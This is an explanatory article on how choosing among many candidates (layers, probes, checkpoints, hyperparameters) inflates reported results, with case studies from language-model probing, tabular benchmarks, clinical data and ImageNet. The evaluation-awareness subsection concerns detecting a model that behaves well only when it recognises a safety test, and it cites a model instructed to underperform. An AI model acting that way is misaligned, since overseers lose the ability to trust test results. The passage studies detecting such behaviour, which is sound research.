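The last column deliberately favours the traditional methods. It combines real differences between data sets with luck on each test set, and the table cannot separate the two. It is useful as an upper limit, because no rule for picking one of these 11 recipes could do better on the same test sets. Even with this advantage, none of the traditional methods came near the latest version of TabPFN, which averaged 0.79 over the whole benchmark. Selection inflation favours the methods that lost, so it strengthens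 the conclusion that poor preprocessing is not the reason.

Luck is likely to matter most in the smallest data sets. Four of the 21 classification data sets contain only 20 spectra each, taken from the skin of people with and without diabetes. A fifth of the spectra are held out, so each test set has four. Koddenbrock and colleagues consider a data set learnable if the best model's F1 score is at least 0.05 higher than the score from always predicting the same class. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms, and is averaged over the classes. Always predicting the same class scores 0.333 on these data, and all four data sets met the criterion.

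Tossing a coin would be a harder baseline to beat. On two test spectra from each class, it gives an average F1 of 0.46. On one of the four data sets, with spectra taken at the thumbnail, the best model scored 0.411. The highest score on any of the four was 0.689, but the benchmark compared 28 models over three random splits. If 28 models guessed independently, the best of them would average more than 0.7. Real models share some mistakes, so the best score expected from chance is lower than that. Rerunning all the models on shuffled labels would give an estimate of it.

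## How does choosing a layer or a probe inflate results on language models?

Probing a language model raises the same difficulty as modelling a spectrum, because both involve far more measurements than examples. Each layer of Llama-3.3-70B produces 8,192 activations per token, while a probe study may have only a few hundred labelled prompts. Trying 80 layers, two token positions, three training sets and five penalties on large weights gives 2,400 candidate probes, even with a single pooling rule.

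Many of these candidates are nearly identical. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so the activations at layer 24 are those at layer 23 plus one layer's contribution. Probes at neighbouring layers therefore behave like one method with slightly different settings, and trying another training set can inflate the best score more than trying another layer.

### 480 probes for evaluation awareness

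Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether Llama-3.3-70B represents the difference between being tested and being used. A model that recognised safety tests might behave well only while taking them. For one training set, the team asked the model whether it knew it was under evaluation, and recorded the activations at the answers "yes" and "no". The probe is the difference between the two average activations, scaled to length 1:

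v = (μ_test − μ_deploy) / ‖μ_test − μ_deploy‖

To score a new prompt, they took the dot product of v with the activations at each token and averaged over the tokens. This kind of probe has no penalty to tune, and the pooling rule stayed the same. The search therefore covered only 80 layers and six training sets, two of which used different contrasts from the same questions.

For each training set, the team picked the layer with the highest AUROC on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), where the task is to tell whether a prompt comes from testing or from real use. They also used SAD to set the decision threshold, maximising the share of test prompts classified correctly plus the share of real prompts classified correctly. The table shows which results come from data that had already influenced a choice.

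| Result | Data | What the data helped to choose |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the six best probes, from 0.642 to 0.829 | SAD | Layer |
| AUROC of the final probe, 0.816, against 0.517 for random probes, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for special characters | SAD | Layer |
| Accuracy on benchmark questions and on ordinary requests and instructions | Five other datasets | Final probe, from the six |
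| Share of prompts classed as tests: 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% | Four deception evaluations | Nothing |

Only the deception results come from data that played no part in the search. Every prompt in those four sets comes from a test, so the percentages are hit rates, and a probe that flagged every prompt would score 100% on all four. The team used Alpaca, a set of short instructions, as a comparison, but they had already used it to help choose the final probe.

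Selection inflation in the AUROC figures is probably small. The SAD validation set has 400 entries. If half are tests, an AUROC near 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.021. Choosing the best of 80 equally good layers would inflate the AUROC by about 0.05 if their errors were independent, and by 0.016 if their errors had a correlation of 0.9. Real differences between the layers would reduce the inflation further. If the activations carried no information, the best of 80 independent probes would score about 0.57 on average, so selection alone could not explain a score of 0.816.

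Probes trained on SAD may also have been validated on their own training entries. The 280 training entries were 70% of the SAD questions, and 280 is exactly 70% of 400, the number of validation entries. An overlap would affect the probe that scored 0.829 but not the final probe, whose training questions came from elsewhere.

Nguyen and colleagues compared their trained probe with random probes at the layer they had already chosen. They drew the random probes' weights from a normal distribution that matched the trained probe's statistics. The trained probe clearly beat the random ones, which shows that an arbitrary direction does not work as well, but this comparison does not control for the search over layers. A control for the search would draw random probes at all 80 layers and keep the best one.

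The conclusions about layers are less secure than the AUROC figures. Four of the six probes did best at layer 23 or 24, and the team infers that the model represents evaluation awareness most distinctly there. But they chose all four layers on the same SAD prompts, so peculiarities of those prompts could have favoured the same layers each time. They also cite an AUROC of 0.642 at layer 71 as evidence that later layers do worse. But with that probe's training set, layer 71 beat every other layer, including 23 and 24, so the low score probably has more to do with the training set than with the layer.

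### Hewitt and Liang's control tasks

John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised a different doubt about probes. A probe may be accurate because the model has encoded some property, or because the probe has learned the task from its own training data. They examined probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. A large enough probe could memorise each word's usual part of speech. It would then need the activations only to identify the word, whether or not they represented any grammar.

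To measure this ability, Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag, drawn in the same proportions as the real tags. If "dog" got tag 14, every "dog" in the training and held-out sentences had tag 14, whatever its role in the sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random tags, and measured its accuracy on the held-out sentences.

Most words in the held-out sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe can do far better than chance on this control task. It can do so only by memorising which tag goes with which word, because the tags have no other pattern. Hewitt and Liang defined

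selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and argued that a good probe has high accuracy and high selectivity. The table gives their results for the first layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural-network probe can memorise random tags nearly as well as it learns real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, a common way to constrain neural networks by randomly switching off units during training, did little to improve the larger probes' selectivity. Other constraints, such as a smaller hidden layer, worked better.

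Hewitt and Liang built a similar control for grammatical dependencies, where the probe must find the word that each word depends on. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). Selectivity is also calculated from held-out scores, however, so a researcher who picked the most selective of 80 layers and reported its selectivity would still report an inflated figure.

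The control also works only if the items given random labels recur between the training and test data, as words do. If each prompt appears only once, memorising random labels for the training prompts doesn't help a probe label new ones. Control accuracy then stays near chance however large the probe is, so high selectivity is weak evidence that the probe has little capacity to memorise.

### Three questions for random labels

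Shuffling labels at a single layer, or at all of them, answers other questions than a control task does.

| Control | What the researcher does | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | Gives each word a fixed random label and retrains the probe | The probe's accuracy does not come from memorising words alone |
| Shuffled labels at one layer | Shuffles labels across examples and refits the probe at that layer | The layer carries information about the labels |
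| Maximum over layers | Shuffles labels, refits at every layer and keeps the best score each time | The best layer's score is higher than the search would usually produce by luck |

Hewitt and Liang's larger probe would easily pass both shuffling tests. Shuffling tags across a large text breaks the link between a word and its usual tag, so a probe that had only memorised words would score well on the real tags and fall to chance on the shuffled ones. The larger probe's low selectivity, 4.5 points, reveals the memorisation problem that these tests miss.

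A linear probe with high selectivity can still score well because the researcher picked the best of many layers. Suppose 80 layers carry no information about two equally common classes, and a researcher tests a probe on each layer with 100 examples. A layer fixed in advance would need 59 correct answers to pass a significance test, but on average three or four of the 80 layers would reach that score by luck. If the layers' errors were independent, the best layer would need 67 correct answers to pass a test based on the maximum score across layers.

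Correlation between layers makes false positives cluster, though it does not change their average number. If layer 30 reaches significance by chance, layers 29 and 31 probably do too. A run of significant layers can therefore reflect a single chance pattern in the sample rather than repeated confirmation.

A control's name does not always show which of these questions it answers. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) probes for differences between two sets of texts and includes a "control task" that replaces the set labels with random ones and reruns the analysis. Because those labels belong to whole texts, which do not recur as words do, a score reliably above chance would indicate a leak in the analysis, for instance in how it scales the activations, and would not measure the probe's ability to memorise.

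### Choosing among 1,089 locations

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) searched the language model Mistral-7B for locations where prompts naming demographic groups with similar opinion survey answers produce similar activations. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured the distance between their survey answers and the distance between their activations, then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. Choosing the location with the highest correlation inflates this score in the same way that choosing the most accurate probe inflates its accuracy.

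The search covered 33 points in the residual stream, the outputs of 32 feed-forward blocks and 1,024 attention heads, which move information between tokens. Robbani used 169 groups, each combining two attributes, such as age and party. The groups fall into six types, with an average of about 28 groups per type. Those 28 groups form 378 pairs, but each group appears in 27 of them, so the correlation is much noisier than one based on 378 independent observations.

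Robbani applied the maximum statistic to the locations to measure how high the best result could be by chance. With shuffled group labels, the 95th percentile for the best of 1,024 heads was between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the type. The real maxima exceeded this level for all six types, with p-values below 0.0005 for four of them and of 0.0025 and 0.0155 for the other two.

Robbani also estimated the correlations at the selected locations using data not used to select them. The first estimate came from choosing the location on three wordings of the prompt and scoring it on a fourth. The second came from choosing it on half of the groups and scoring it on the other half, over 200 random splits. The table shows the range of the two estimates beside the selected maximum.

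| Attributes | Selected maximum | Held-out estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.59–0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.41–0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30–0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21–0.32 |

The selected maximum exceeds the held-out estimates by 0.05 to 0.24, and the largest gap is for race and religion, where the relation is weakest. These gaps only approximate selection inflation. Choosing a head with half of the groups is less reliable than choosing with all of them, so the split-half estimate may come from a worse head, which would exaggerate the gap. Scoring on a new wording uses the same groups, so it cannot remove luck that comes from those groups.

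A held-out correlation of 0.21 is not comparable to the 0.34 that noise can reach. The 0.34 is a threshold for the best of 1,024 heads, whereas the held-out estimate comes from data that was not used to choose a head.

In a second model, Qwen3-8B, the best correlation for race and religion was 0.41, which on its own would look like a moderate relation. The maximum-statistic test gave a p-value of 0.15, so a search of this size could easily find such a value by luck. For age and party in the same model, the selected maximum fell from 0.78 to 0.49 on the held-out wording, although the relation was clearly significant.

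Comparing the best results of two searches is also unfair when one search has more candidates. In Mistral-7B, the best attention head had a higher correlation than the best point in the residual stream for every type, but it was chosen from 1,024 heads, and the best point from only 33. If there were no real relation and the errors were independent, the best of 1,024 correlations would average about 3.2 standard errors above zero, and the best of 33 about 2.1.

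Robbani therefore ran the same selection separately on the heads, the residual stream and 1,024 random projections of the residual stream, each with as many dimensions as a head. On held-out data, the heads still scored clearly higher for religion and party, at 0.44 against 0.17 for the residual stream and 0.18 for the projections. For education and income they scored only slightly higher, at 0.54 against 0.51 and 0.49.

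The best head was also uncertain. For religion and party, the split-half search chose the same head in 87 of 200 divisions, while for race and religion the choice was close to random. When Robbani used the head chosen 87 times for all six types, it gave correlations between 0.33 and 0.67. Fixing one head avoids a separate choice for each type, but this head stood out because it appeared repeatedly in the top-ten lists, so its selection was not fully independent of these results.

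### Comparing each layer with its own shufflings

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 prompts that asked for a slightly inappropriate reply, such as one in the wrong tone. The model asked for clarification on 42 and gave a substantive answer to the other 58. Jalal-Kamali fitted a separate penalised logistic regression at every fourth layer, 20 in all, to predict which the model would do from its activations at the last token before the response. The penalty was chosen by nested cross-validation.

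Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two classes, rose from 0.63 at the first layer to a peak of 0.866. Jalal-Kamali then shuffled the labels 200 times for each layer and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of penalty. From layer 16 onward, the real score was higher than all 200 scores from shuffled labels, so the p-value was the smallest that 200 shuffles can give, 1/201 or about 0.005.

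This test accounts for the choice of penalty but not the choice of layer. A Bonferroni correction for 20 layers would raise even that minimum p-value to about 0.10. If every layer used the same shuffled labels, taking the highest score across layers for each shuffle would give a test that accounts for both choices, without any extra fitting.

The result would almost certainly remain above chance after correcting for the choice of layer. With 42 examples in one class and 58 in the other, balanced accuracy at chance has a standard error of about 0.05, so the best of 20 independent layers at chance would average roughly 0.59. The observed peak is about seven standard errors above 0.5.

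The height of the peak is less certain than its significance. All 11 layers tested from 36 to 76 scored between 0.83 and 0.87, and a score near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.036 on these prompts. If the 11 layers were equally good, the highest score would exceed their true accuracy by about half the range, or two percentage points. The abstract reports the peak score, 0.87, as the probe's accuracy.

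### When the null leaves something fixed

A random-label control that reruns the search can still be misleading if it holds some other estimated quantity fixed. Braun found two cases of this while developing a test for benchmark contamination, where a model's training data included the questions used to evaluate it. The test trains a probe at each layer to separate suspect questions from questions the model should not have seen. It then combines the accuracies of all layers into one number, using weights fixed in advance, which avoids having to choose the best layer.

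A researcher can judge such a result by bootstrapping the questions and recalculating the score each time. If the researcher does not refit the probe each time, the bootstrap measures only how much the score varies with the choice of test questions. It misses the variation due to the choice of training questions, because different training questions would have produced a different probe.

In simulations without contamination, this bootstrap gave false alarms in 3.0% to 8.7% of runs, compared with an intended rate of 5%. Shuffling the labels and refitting the probe each time gave false alarms in 2.0% to 2.5% of runs. Each setting had only a few dozen runs, so even 8.7% could be compatible with a true rate of 5%. The argument for refitting is stronger than the evidence from these simulations, and it applies to any confidence interval calculated from a fixed set of predictions.

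Braun found a similar omission in the permutation test itself. Even without contamination, a probe can tell two sets of questions apart by their wording, and more easily at some layers than at others. The analysis therefore subtracts a baseline. To estimate it, the program splits the clean questions in two by a surface feature, trains probes to separate the halves and records their accuracy at each layer.

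The permutation test treated this baseline as known, but it varied with the random seed used for the split. Its standard deviation across seeds was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled scores. Including this variation raised the study's only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

### How the choice of checkpoint can create a gain

Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) showed in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* that the rule for choosing a checkpoint, a saved state of a neural network during training, can make useless measurements appear helpful. They studied vision transformers, which classify images, but research on language models often uses the same kind of probe. Their probes predicted whether the image classifier had answered correctly. One probe used the classifier's outputs, such as its confidence, and the other used those outputs plus routing signals, which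 describe how information passes through the classifier.

The team built a test in which routing signals could add nothing to the classifier's confidence. They kept the real outputs and routing signals but replaced the record of right and wrong answers with labels drawn from a formula that depended only on that confidence. A linear probe never showed a gain from routing, but a small neural network showed a gain in 308 of 600 comparisons based on confidence alone.

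The network's training program kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, but the researchers compared probes by log loss, which also penalises inaccurate probabilities. Two checkpoints with the same yes-or-no answers can have very different log losses. To isolate the effect of the selection rule, they trained each network for 100 passes over the data and used each rule to pick a checkpoint from the same run. Selecting by validation accuracy produced false gains in 50 of 120 comparisons, while selecting by validation log loss produced none.

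Selecting by accuracy tended to pick the probe without routing too early, after 18 passes on average, when its log loss was still poor. Selecting by log loss picked it after 56 passes on average. For the probe with routing, the averages were closer, at 37 passes by accuracy and 42 by log loss. The apparent gain therefore came mainly from comparing a reasonably trained probe with an undertrained one. A separate implementation of the network produced 83 false gains when probes were selected by accuracy and none when they were selected by log loss. Replacing the routing signals with random numbers produced 80 false gains with accuracy and none with log loss.

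This error differs from ordinary selection inflation. The program chose each checkpoint on a small part of the training data and then scored it on other examples, so the choice did not inflate either probe's score. But the rule handicapped one probe more than the other, which made the difference between their scores misleading, and nested cross-validation would not have prevented that.

Changing the rule removed the false gains but did not make the comparison sensitive to small real ones. When Liang and colleagues added real information worth about 0.005 nats (natural-log units) of log loss to the routing signals, the corrected comparison missed it in all 20 trials in each of two settings. A conditional permutation test, which replaces each image's routing signals with others plausible for the same outputs and then retrains the probe, detected it in 11 of 20 trials in one setting and 10 of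 20 in the other.

An earlier version of the label experiment used a different formula in each fold, so two images with identical outputs could have different chances of being labelled correct. Because the labels depended on the fold as well as on the outputs, the null was not exact. The main results use a single formula, fitted on separate data and then frozen, so the null is exact for that formula.

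The conditional permutation test would be exact only if the researchers knew the true relation between outputs and routing signals. Because they had to estimate it, they could only measure the test's false-alarm rate, not guarantee it. In the label experiment, 59 of 3,840 tests gave false alarms.

### Probes that read the wording

A probe can pass the control task, the single-layer test and the maximum-over-layers test while detecting the wording of the prompts instead of the intended property. Shuffling the labels cannot show which of the two the probe detects, just as it could not distinguish the disease from drift in the laboratory's instrument.

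Jalal-Kamali measured how much a probe could learn from the prompts alone by training one on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not written the responses. This probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, because ambiguous prompts were more likely to lead to a request for clarification and the small model also represented that ambiguity. The study reports a 14-point lead for the large model, based on its peak score. The lead is 11 points at the lower end of the plateau. Some of the lead may come from the larger model representing the same prompt in more detail.

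Nguyen and colleagues compared their probe with prompt length and special characters, both weak baselines. A classifier that used all the words in a prompt could also use differences in topic and style. The probe's errors suggest that such differences matter, since it tended to classify structured prompts as tests and misclassified some ordinary users' mathematics questions as benchmark questions.

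A poor text classifier makes a probe look better by comparison. In Braun's simulations, the two sets differed only in surface features, and the text classifier was given either 96 or 1,200 measurements. With 1,200, it overfitted and its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%. Subtracting the text classifier's accuracy from the best layer's score gave false alarms in 3% of runs with 96 measurements and 99% with 1,200.

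Robbani checked whether the groups' names could explain the survey-like arrangement. A small text model given only words such as "Democrat" or "Hindu" produced distances that correlated with the survey at 0.21 to 0.64. After allowing for this, the best general-purpose head still correlated with the survey at 0.35 to 0.59 for five of the six types. For education and income, its correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.35, probably because the words for levels of schooling and income have a natural order. For race and religion, it was 0.23, with a p-value of 0.056.

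Even a probe that detects the right property does not show that the model uses it. Jalal-Kamali took the direction that separated the two kinds of response and added it to the model's activations, which raised requests for clarification from 40% to 86% of 50 test prompts. Subtracting the direction reduced them to zero. When Nguyen and colleagues added their evaluation-awareness direction to a model they had told to underperform on a test, the model recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy.

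## How large is the inflation in practice, and when is it small?

Two large experiments from 2026 seem to disagree about how much selection inflation matters because they used different baselines. Roth deliberately introduced errors into analyses of 2,047 data sets and ranked choosing by test score among the most damaging, comparing the winner with a randomly picked candidate. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 neural networks and compared the winner with the candidate that a careful researcher would have chosen. They found that choosing by test score usually raised the reported accuracy only slightly.

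### Choosing by test score on 2,047 data sets

Roth's data sets are tables with one row per example and two classes to predict, mostly from the public collection OpenML. The median table has 1,901 rows and 18 features. For each table, Roth ran the same analysis correctly and with one deliberate error, then recorded the difference in AUROC.

Roth assembled 19 candidates to imitate a researcher who chooses by test score: nine random forests, five logistic regressions and five decision trees. For the faulty analysis, Roth took k of them at random and reported the highest test score, while the correct analysis used just one picked at random.

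| Candidates compared (k) | Average difference in AUROC | Data sets with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.021 | 20% |
| 2 | −0.002 | 33% |
| 5 | +0.022 | 84% |
| 10 | +0.040 | 92% |
| 19 | +0.044 | 92% |

With one candidate there is nothing to choose, so the difference should average zero. Instead it averages −0.021, about 25 standard errors below zero. Roth attributes this to noise in a single test score, but that noise would largely cancel out over 2,047 data sets, so the two analyses must differ in some other way. If the same offset affects every row of the table, choosing among ten candidates raised the score by 0.061, not 0.040.

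Roth's related experiment on choosing among whole algorithms has a similar problem. The difference was +0.013 whether there were 1, 5 or 11 algorithms to choose from, so choosing among them cannot have caused it.

Preprocessing errors that involve no labels hardly mattered. Scaling the features with all the rows, including the test rows, left the average AUROC unchanged to three decimal places. Even with 50 rows, it added 0.005. When Roth chained scaling, encoding and principal component analysis on all the rows, the score was 0.007 lower than in the correct analysis.

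### How much of Roth's gap is luck?

Roth also cut the larger data sets down to fixed numbers of rows. In the table below, the figures up to 2,000 rows are averages over 239 data sets, and the rest are averages over 152 larger ones.

| Rows | Gain from the best candidate | Gain from the best of ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.115 | +0.137 |
| 200 | +0.068 | +0.084 |
| 500 | +0.049 | +0.060 |
| 2,000 | +0.053 | +0.059 |
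| 5,000 | +0.036 | +0.007 |
| 10,000 | +0.039 | +0.005 |

Gains due to luck shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so they should be about 14 times smaller with 10,000 rows than with 50. If the whole gain from choosing a candidate were luck, it would have fallen from 0.115 to 0.008, but it was 0.039 at 10,000 rows and 0.035 at 100,000. Roth concludes that most of the remaining gain is a real difference in quality, because random forests predict better than logistic regression on these data sets.

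For a data set of about 1,900 rows, Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the gain from selection. The estimate assumes that classifiers trained from different seeds are equally good, so any gain from picking the best seed is luck. At 2,000 rows, picking the best seed gained as much as picking the best candidate, so under this assumption little of the gain reflects real differences between candidates. Roth acknowledges not having tested the assumption.

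However, luck alone does not explain the seed figures. If it did, they would have halved between 500 and 2,000 rows, but they stayed at about 0.06. They would then have fallen by a factor of 1.6 between 2,000 and 5,000 rows, but they fell by a factor of eight. The data sets included also change between those two sizes, which may explain the drop. Roth's estimate of the share due to luck falls from 88% to 16% over the same interval, so it may depend heavily on which data sets are included. Across the full-sized data sets, the gain from choosing among ten candidates had almost no correlation with the number of rows (−0.04). If most of the gain were luck, it should have been clearly smaller in the larger data sets.

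Roth also gives two different figures for the gain from picking the best of ten seeds. In one experiment it was 0.045. In another it was 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression, which gives the same answer from every seed. Roth does not explain the discrepancy. In a separate check, the median standard deviation of a random forest's AUROC across seeds was 0.0027, which would make the best of ten only about 0.004 too high, though a few unstable data sets could raise the average gain well above that. In the experiment with the 0.045 gain, the seed may also have changed how the data were divided into folds, which would add variation, but Roth does not say whether it did. If 0.016 is the right measure of luck, luck accounts for about 40% of the 0.040 gain rather than 90%.

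Roth is the paper's only author and also develops software meant to prevent these errors. Epagogy Research's web page *Research Papers* describes the work as a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and Roth has not yet published the raw results. The near-zero effect of scaling is easier to trust than the split between luck and quality, because it does not depend on the assumption about seeds.

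### Measuring the luck alone

A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Fregonara and colleagues tuned hyperparameters on five benchmarks: MNIST-1D (short artificial signals), CIFAR-10 and three language tasks from the GLUE collection. The language tasks are to decide whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

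On each benchmark, the team made 30 runs with each of eight network designs. Each run used a new random split of the data, with validation and test sets of equal size. Within each run, the team trained 30 versions of the network with random settings and seeds, then picked the version with the highest validation accuracy and the version with the highest test accuracy. The gap is the difference in test accuracy between the two.

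On average, this gap equals selection inflation. The validation winner's test score is unbiased because the test set wasn't used to choose that network. The two winners are equally good on average because each was chosen using a random half of the same leftover examples. The gap therefore measures only luck, while Roth's figure also includes the real gain from searching.

The table compares the gap with a ceiling. For each benchmark, the ceiling is the value the best-of-K formula gives for 30 equally good candidates with independent errors at that benchmark's average accuracy.

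| Benchmark | Test examples (approx.) | Average gap (points) | Ceiling (points) | Runs with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 48% |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 20% |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 41% |
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 26% |

Inflation was between a quarter and a half of the ceiling, and it was worse in some settings than in others. Networks trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes. Almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs had no gap, nearly always because the same network scored highest on both sets.

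The team reports a statistically significant effect for all 40 combinations of network and benchmark. That was almost guaranteed, because the test winner by definition has the highest test score of the 30, so the gap can never be negative. The size of the gap is more informative than its significance.

Fregonara and colleagues call the gap small because, in 35 of the 40 combinations, it was smaller than the standard deviation of the network's score across runs. But most of that variation comes from which examples land in the test set. On CIFAR-10 the standard deviation averaged 0.25 points, and sampling 11,040 images alone accounts for 0.23. A larger test set shrinks both the gap and this noise, so comparing them is a poor way to judge whether the gap matters. Averaging 30 runs would also cut the noise to less than a fifth but leave the inflation unchanged, because inflation always pushes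 the score up.

The team also tested the CIFAR-10 winners on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 images collected by Recht and colleagues. Networks chosen by test accuracy got 86.12% right, and those chosen by validation accuracy got 86.16%. The 0.12-point advantage disappeared, as expected if it came from luck, and choosing by test score did not produce worse networks. Choosing by accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 raised the score there by about 0.4 points. Scores on CIFAR-10.1 are about 3.4 times as noisy because it has fewer images and the networks are less accurate on it, which roughly accounts for the gain being 0.4 points instead of 0.12.

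### Do the rankings survive?

Tuning every network on the test set did not change the ranking of the networks on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 or RTE. On MRPC and CoLA, two adjacent networks switched ranks. The top network did not change on any of the five benchmarks. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set may do little harm to a leaderboard if everyone does it, and they encourage researchers to admit the practice.

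These rankings use averages over 30 runs, which removes most of the noise. A leaderboard usually has one test set and often one run per network. On RTE, the top two networks differed by 0.5 points, while single runs typically varied by about two points, so comparing one run of each could easily reverse their order under either way of choosing.

It also matters whether everyone selects on the test set. On MNIST-1D, the second-best network scored 64.96% when selected by test accuracy, while the best network scored 64.59% when selected by validation accuracy. A researcher who tuned the weaker design on the test set would therefore have beaten a more careful competitor using the better one. The same reversal at the top would occur on MRPC and RTE. Such mixed comparisons are likely, because practice varies. According to Fregonara and colleagues, the code for the language model RoBERTa keeps the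 checkpoint with the best accuracy on GLUE's public development set and reports that accuracy as the result. GLUE's organisers withhold the labels of the official test sets, so researchers often use the development set for both selection and reporting.

Random search with 30 tries is also a mild test. The program picked each setting without using earlier scores, whereas people and more advanced search programs build on what has worked. Each gap covers one search, not years in which many groups reuse the same test set. The team repeated the experiment for one MNIST-1D network with 100 settings. The two winners had equal test scores in 53% of runs, compared with 57% before, and the team took this as evidence that the small search had not caused the many zero gaps. But they also enlarged the test set from about 736 examples to 10,000, which reduces inflation, so the experiment can't show how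 much inflation 100 settings would produce on the smaller set.

### Two small clinical data sets

Medical data sets are often much smaller than these benchmarks. In *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification*, Yang and Zhao (2026) re-examined a public data set of 400 records, 250 of them from people with chronic kidney disease. An earlier study had reported 99% accuracy. They compared 54 candidates on 280 of the records and held out the other 120. The candidates were every combination of two ways of filling in missing values, three sets of features and nine classifiers.

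They then used nested cross-validation to measure the effect of the search. The selected candidates averaged 99.4% accuracy in the inner cross-validation that chose them and 98.5% on the outer folds, a difference of 0.9 points. Narrower searches over 18 or 20 candidates gave differences of 0.1 to 0.7 points. The differences might have been larger if Yang and Zhao had selected candidates by accuracy alone, but they ranked them by AUROC and used accuracy only to break ties.

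Choosing by accuracy on the 120 holdout records would have produced a perfect score, which eight of the 54 candidates achieved. A classifier with a true accuracy of 98.5% has about a one-in-six chance of getting all 120 right, so a perfect score among 54 candidates is unsurprising. The inflation looks small partly because accuracy was already close to its maximum. The error rate was 0.62% in the inner cross-validation and 1.55% in the outer folds, so the search made errors look less than half as common as they were.

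Yang and Zhao also measured label leakage. Before cross-validation, they fitted all the preprocessing to the 280 records, including a step that used the labels to pick eight of the 24 features. This changed average accuracy by at most 0.3 points for each combination of feature set and method for missing values.

The same mistake had a far larger effect on the Parkinson's blood data, where Datta and Miranda Soberanis got an AUROC of 0.998 with it and 0.711 without it. With only 59 people, the size of the difference is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.48). A random forest's AUROC showed a similar drop, from 0.963 with the mistake to 0.747 without it.

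The effect of label leakage depends strongly on the ratio of features to examples. The kidney data had 24 features for 280 records, while the Parkinson's data had 22,277 features for 59 people. Roth found the same pattern. Using all the labels to pick features added 0.001 to AUROC on 72 ordinary tables, but 0.018 on 49 tables with more than one feature for every ten rows.

Correcting these errors does not make either classifier ready for patients. In the kidney data, people with the disease had more missing values, and a classifier given only which values were missing reached an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. In the Parkinson's data, gene activity could separate two groups of patients who all had the disease but were recruited at different times, with an AUROC of 0.906. Datta and Miranda Soberanis also analysed voice recordings from 32 people. When they kept each person's recordings in the same fold,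 AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.693, a drop far larger than the inflation from most of the searches described here.

### The dispute over ImageNet

The experiments so far each cover a single search. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 provide evidence of what happens when many researchers choose by the same test set for years. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new images and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points. In 2019, they found drops of 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Roth blames the ImageNet drops on reuse of the test set, while Fregonara and colleagues accept the original explanation that the new images were slightly harder.

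Recht and colleagues found that each point gained on the old images corresponded to more than one point on the new images, which supports the explanation that the new images are harder. The drops are also too large to come from picking the best of many classifiers. The usual ImageNet test set contains 50,000 images, so a classifier that gets 75% right has a standard error of about 0.2 points. The best of a million independent, equally good classifiers would still overstate its true accuracy by less than one point on average. Researchers who build new networks from earlier results can produce more inflation than that, but explaining 11 points this way would require networks closely adapted to those particular images. Fregonara and colleagues also cite research showing that networks trained on the same benchmark make very similar predictions, so their scores differ less by chance and picking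 the best one produces less inflation.

The new test sets show that reuse did not cause most of the drop, but they do not rule out some inflation or measure it exactly. If reuse had raised every network's score by half a point, the effect of the harder images would hide it.

### What makes the inflation large or small

The number of examples used for selection has the clearest effect on inflation, which shrinks as that number grows. Roth's gain from picking the best seed fell to 0.005 at 10,000 rows. Fregonara and colleagues found 1.8 points of inflation with 509 examples and 0.12 points with 11,040 test images.

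If a researcher tries 30 settings of a classifier that is about 80% accurate, the ceiling is 5.8 points with 200 test examples and 0.58 points with 20,000. If inflation is between a quarter and a half of the ceiling, as in the neural-network experiments, it is 1.4 to 2.9 points with the smaller test set and 0.14 to 0.29 points with the larger one. Those fractions come from only five benchmarks and one kind of search, so they give a rough range at best.

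Inflation comes closer to the ceiling when no candidate is really better than the others. On the shuffled prostate data, it was about nine points, against a ceiling of 13. A weak signal therefore increases the risk of large inflation, because it leaves the candidates' true scores close together. In Roth's largest data sets, where some candidates were clearly better, most of the winner's lead was real.

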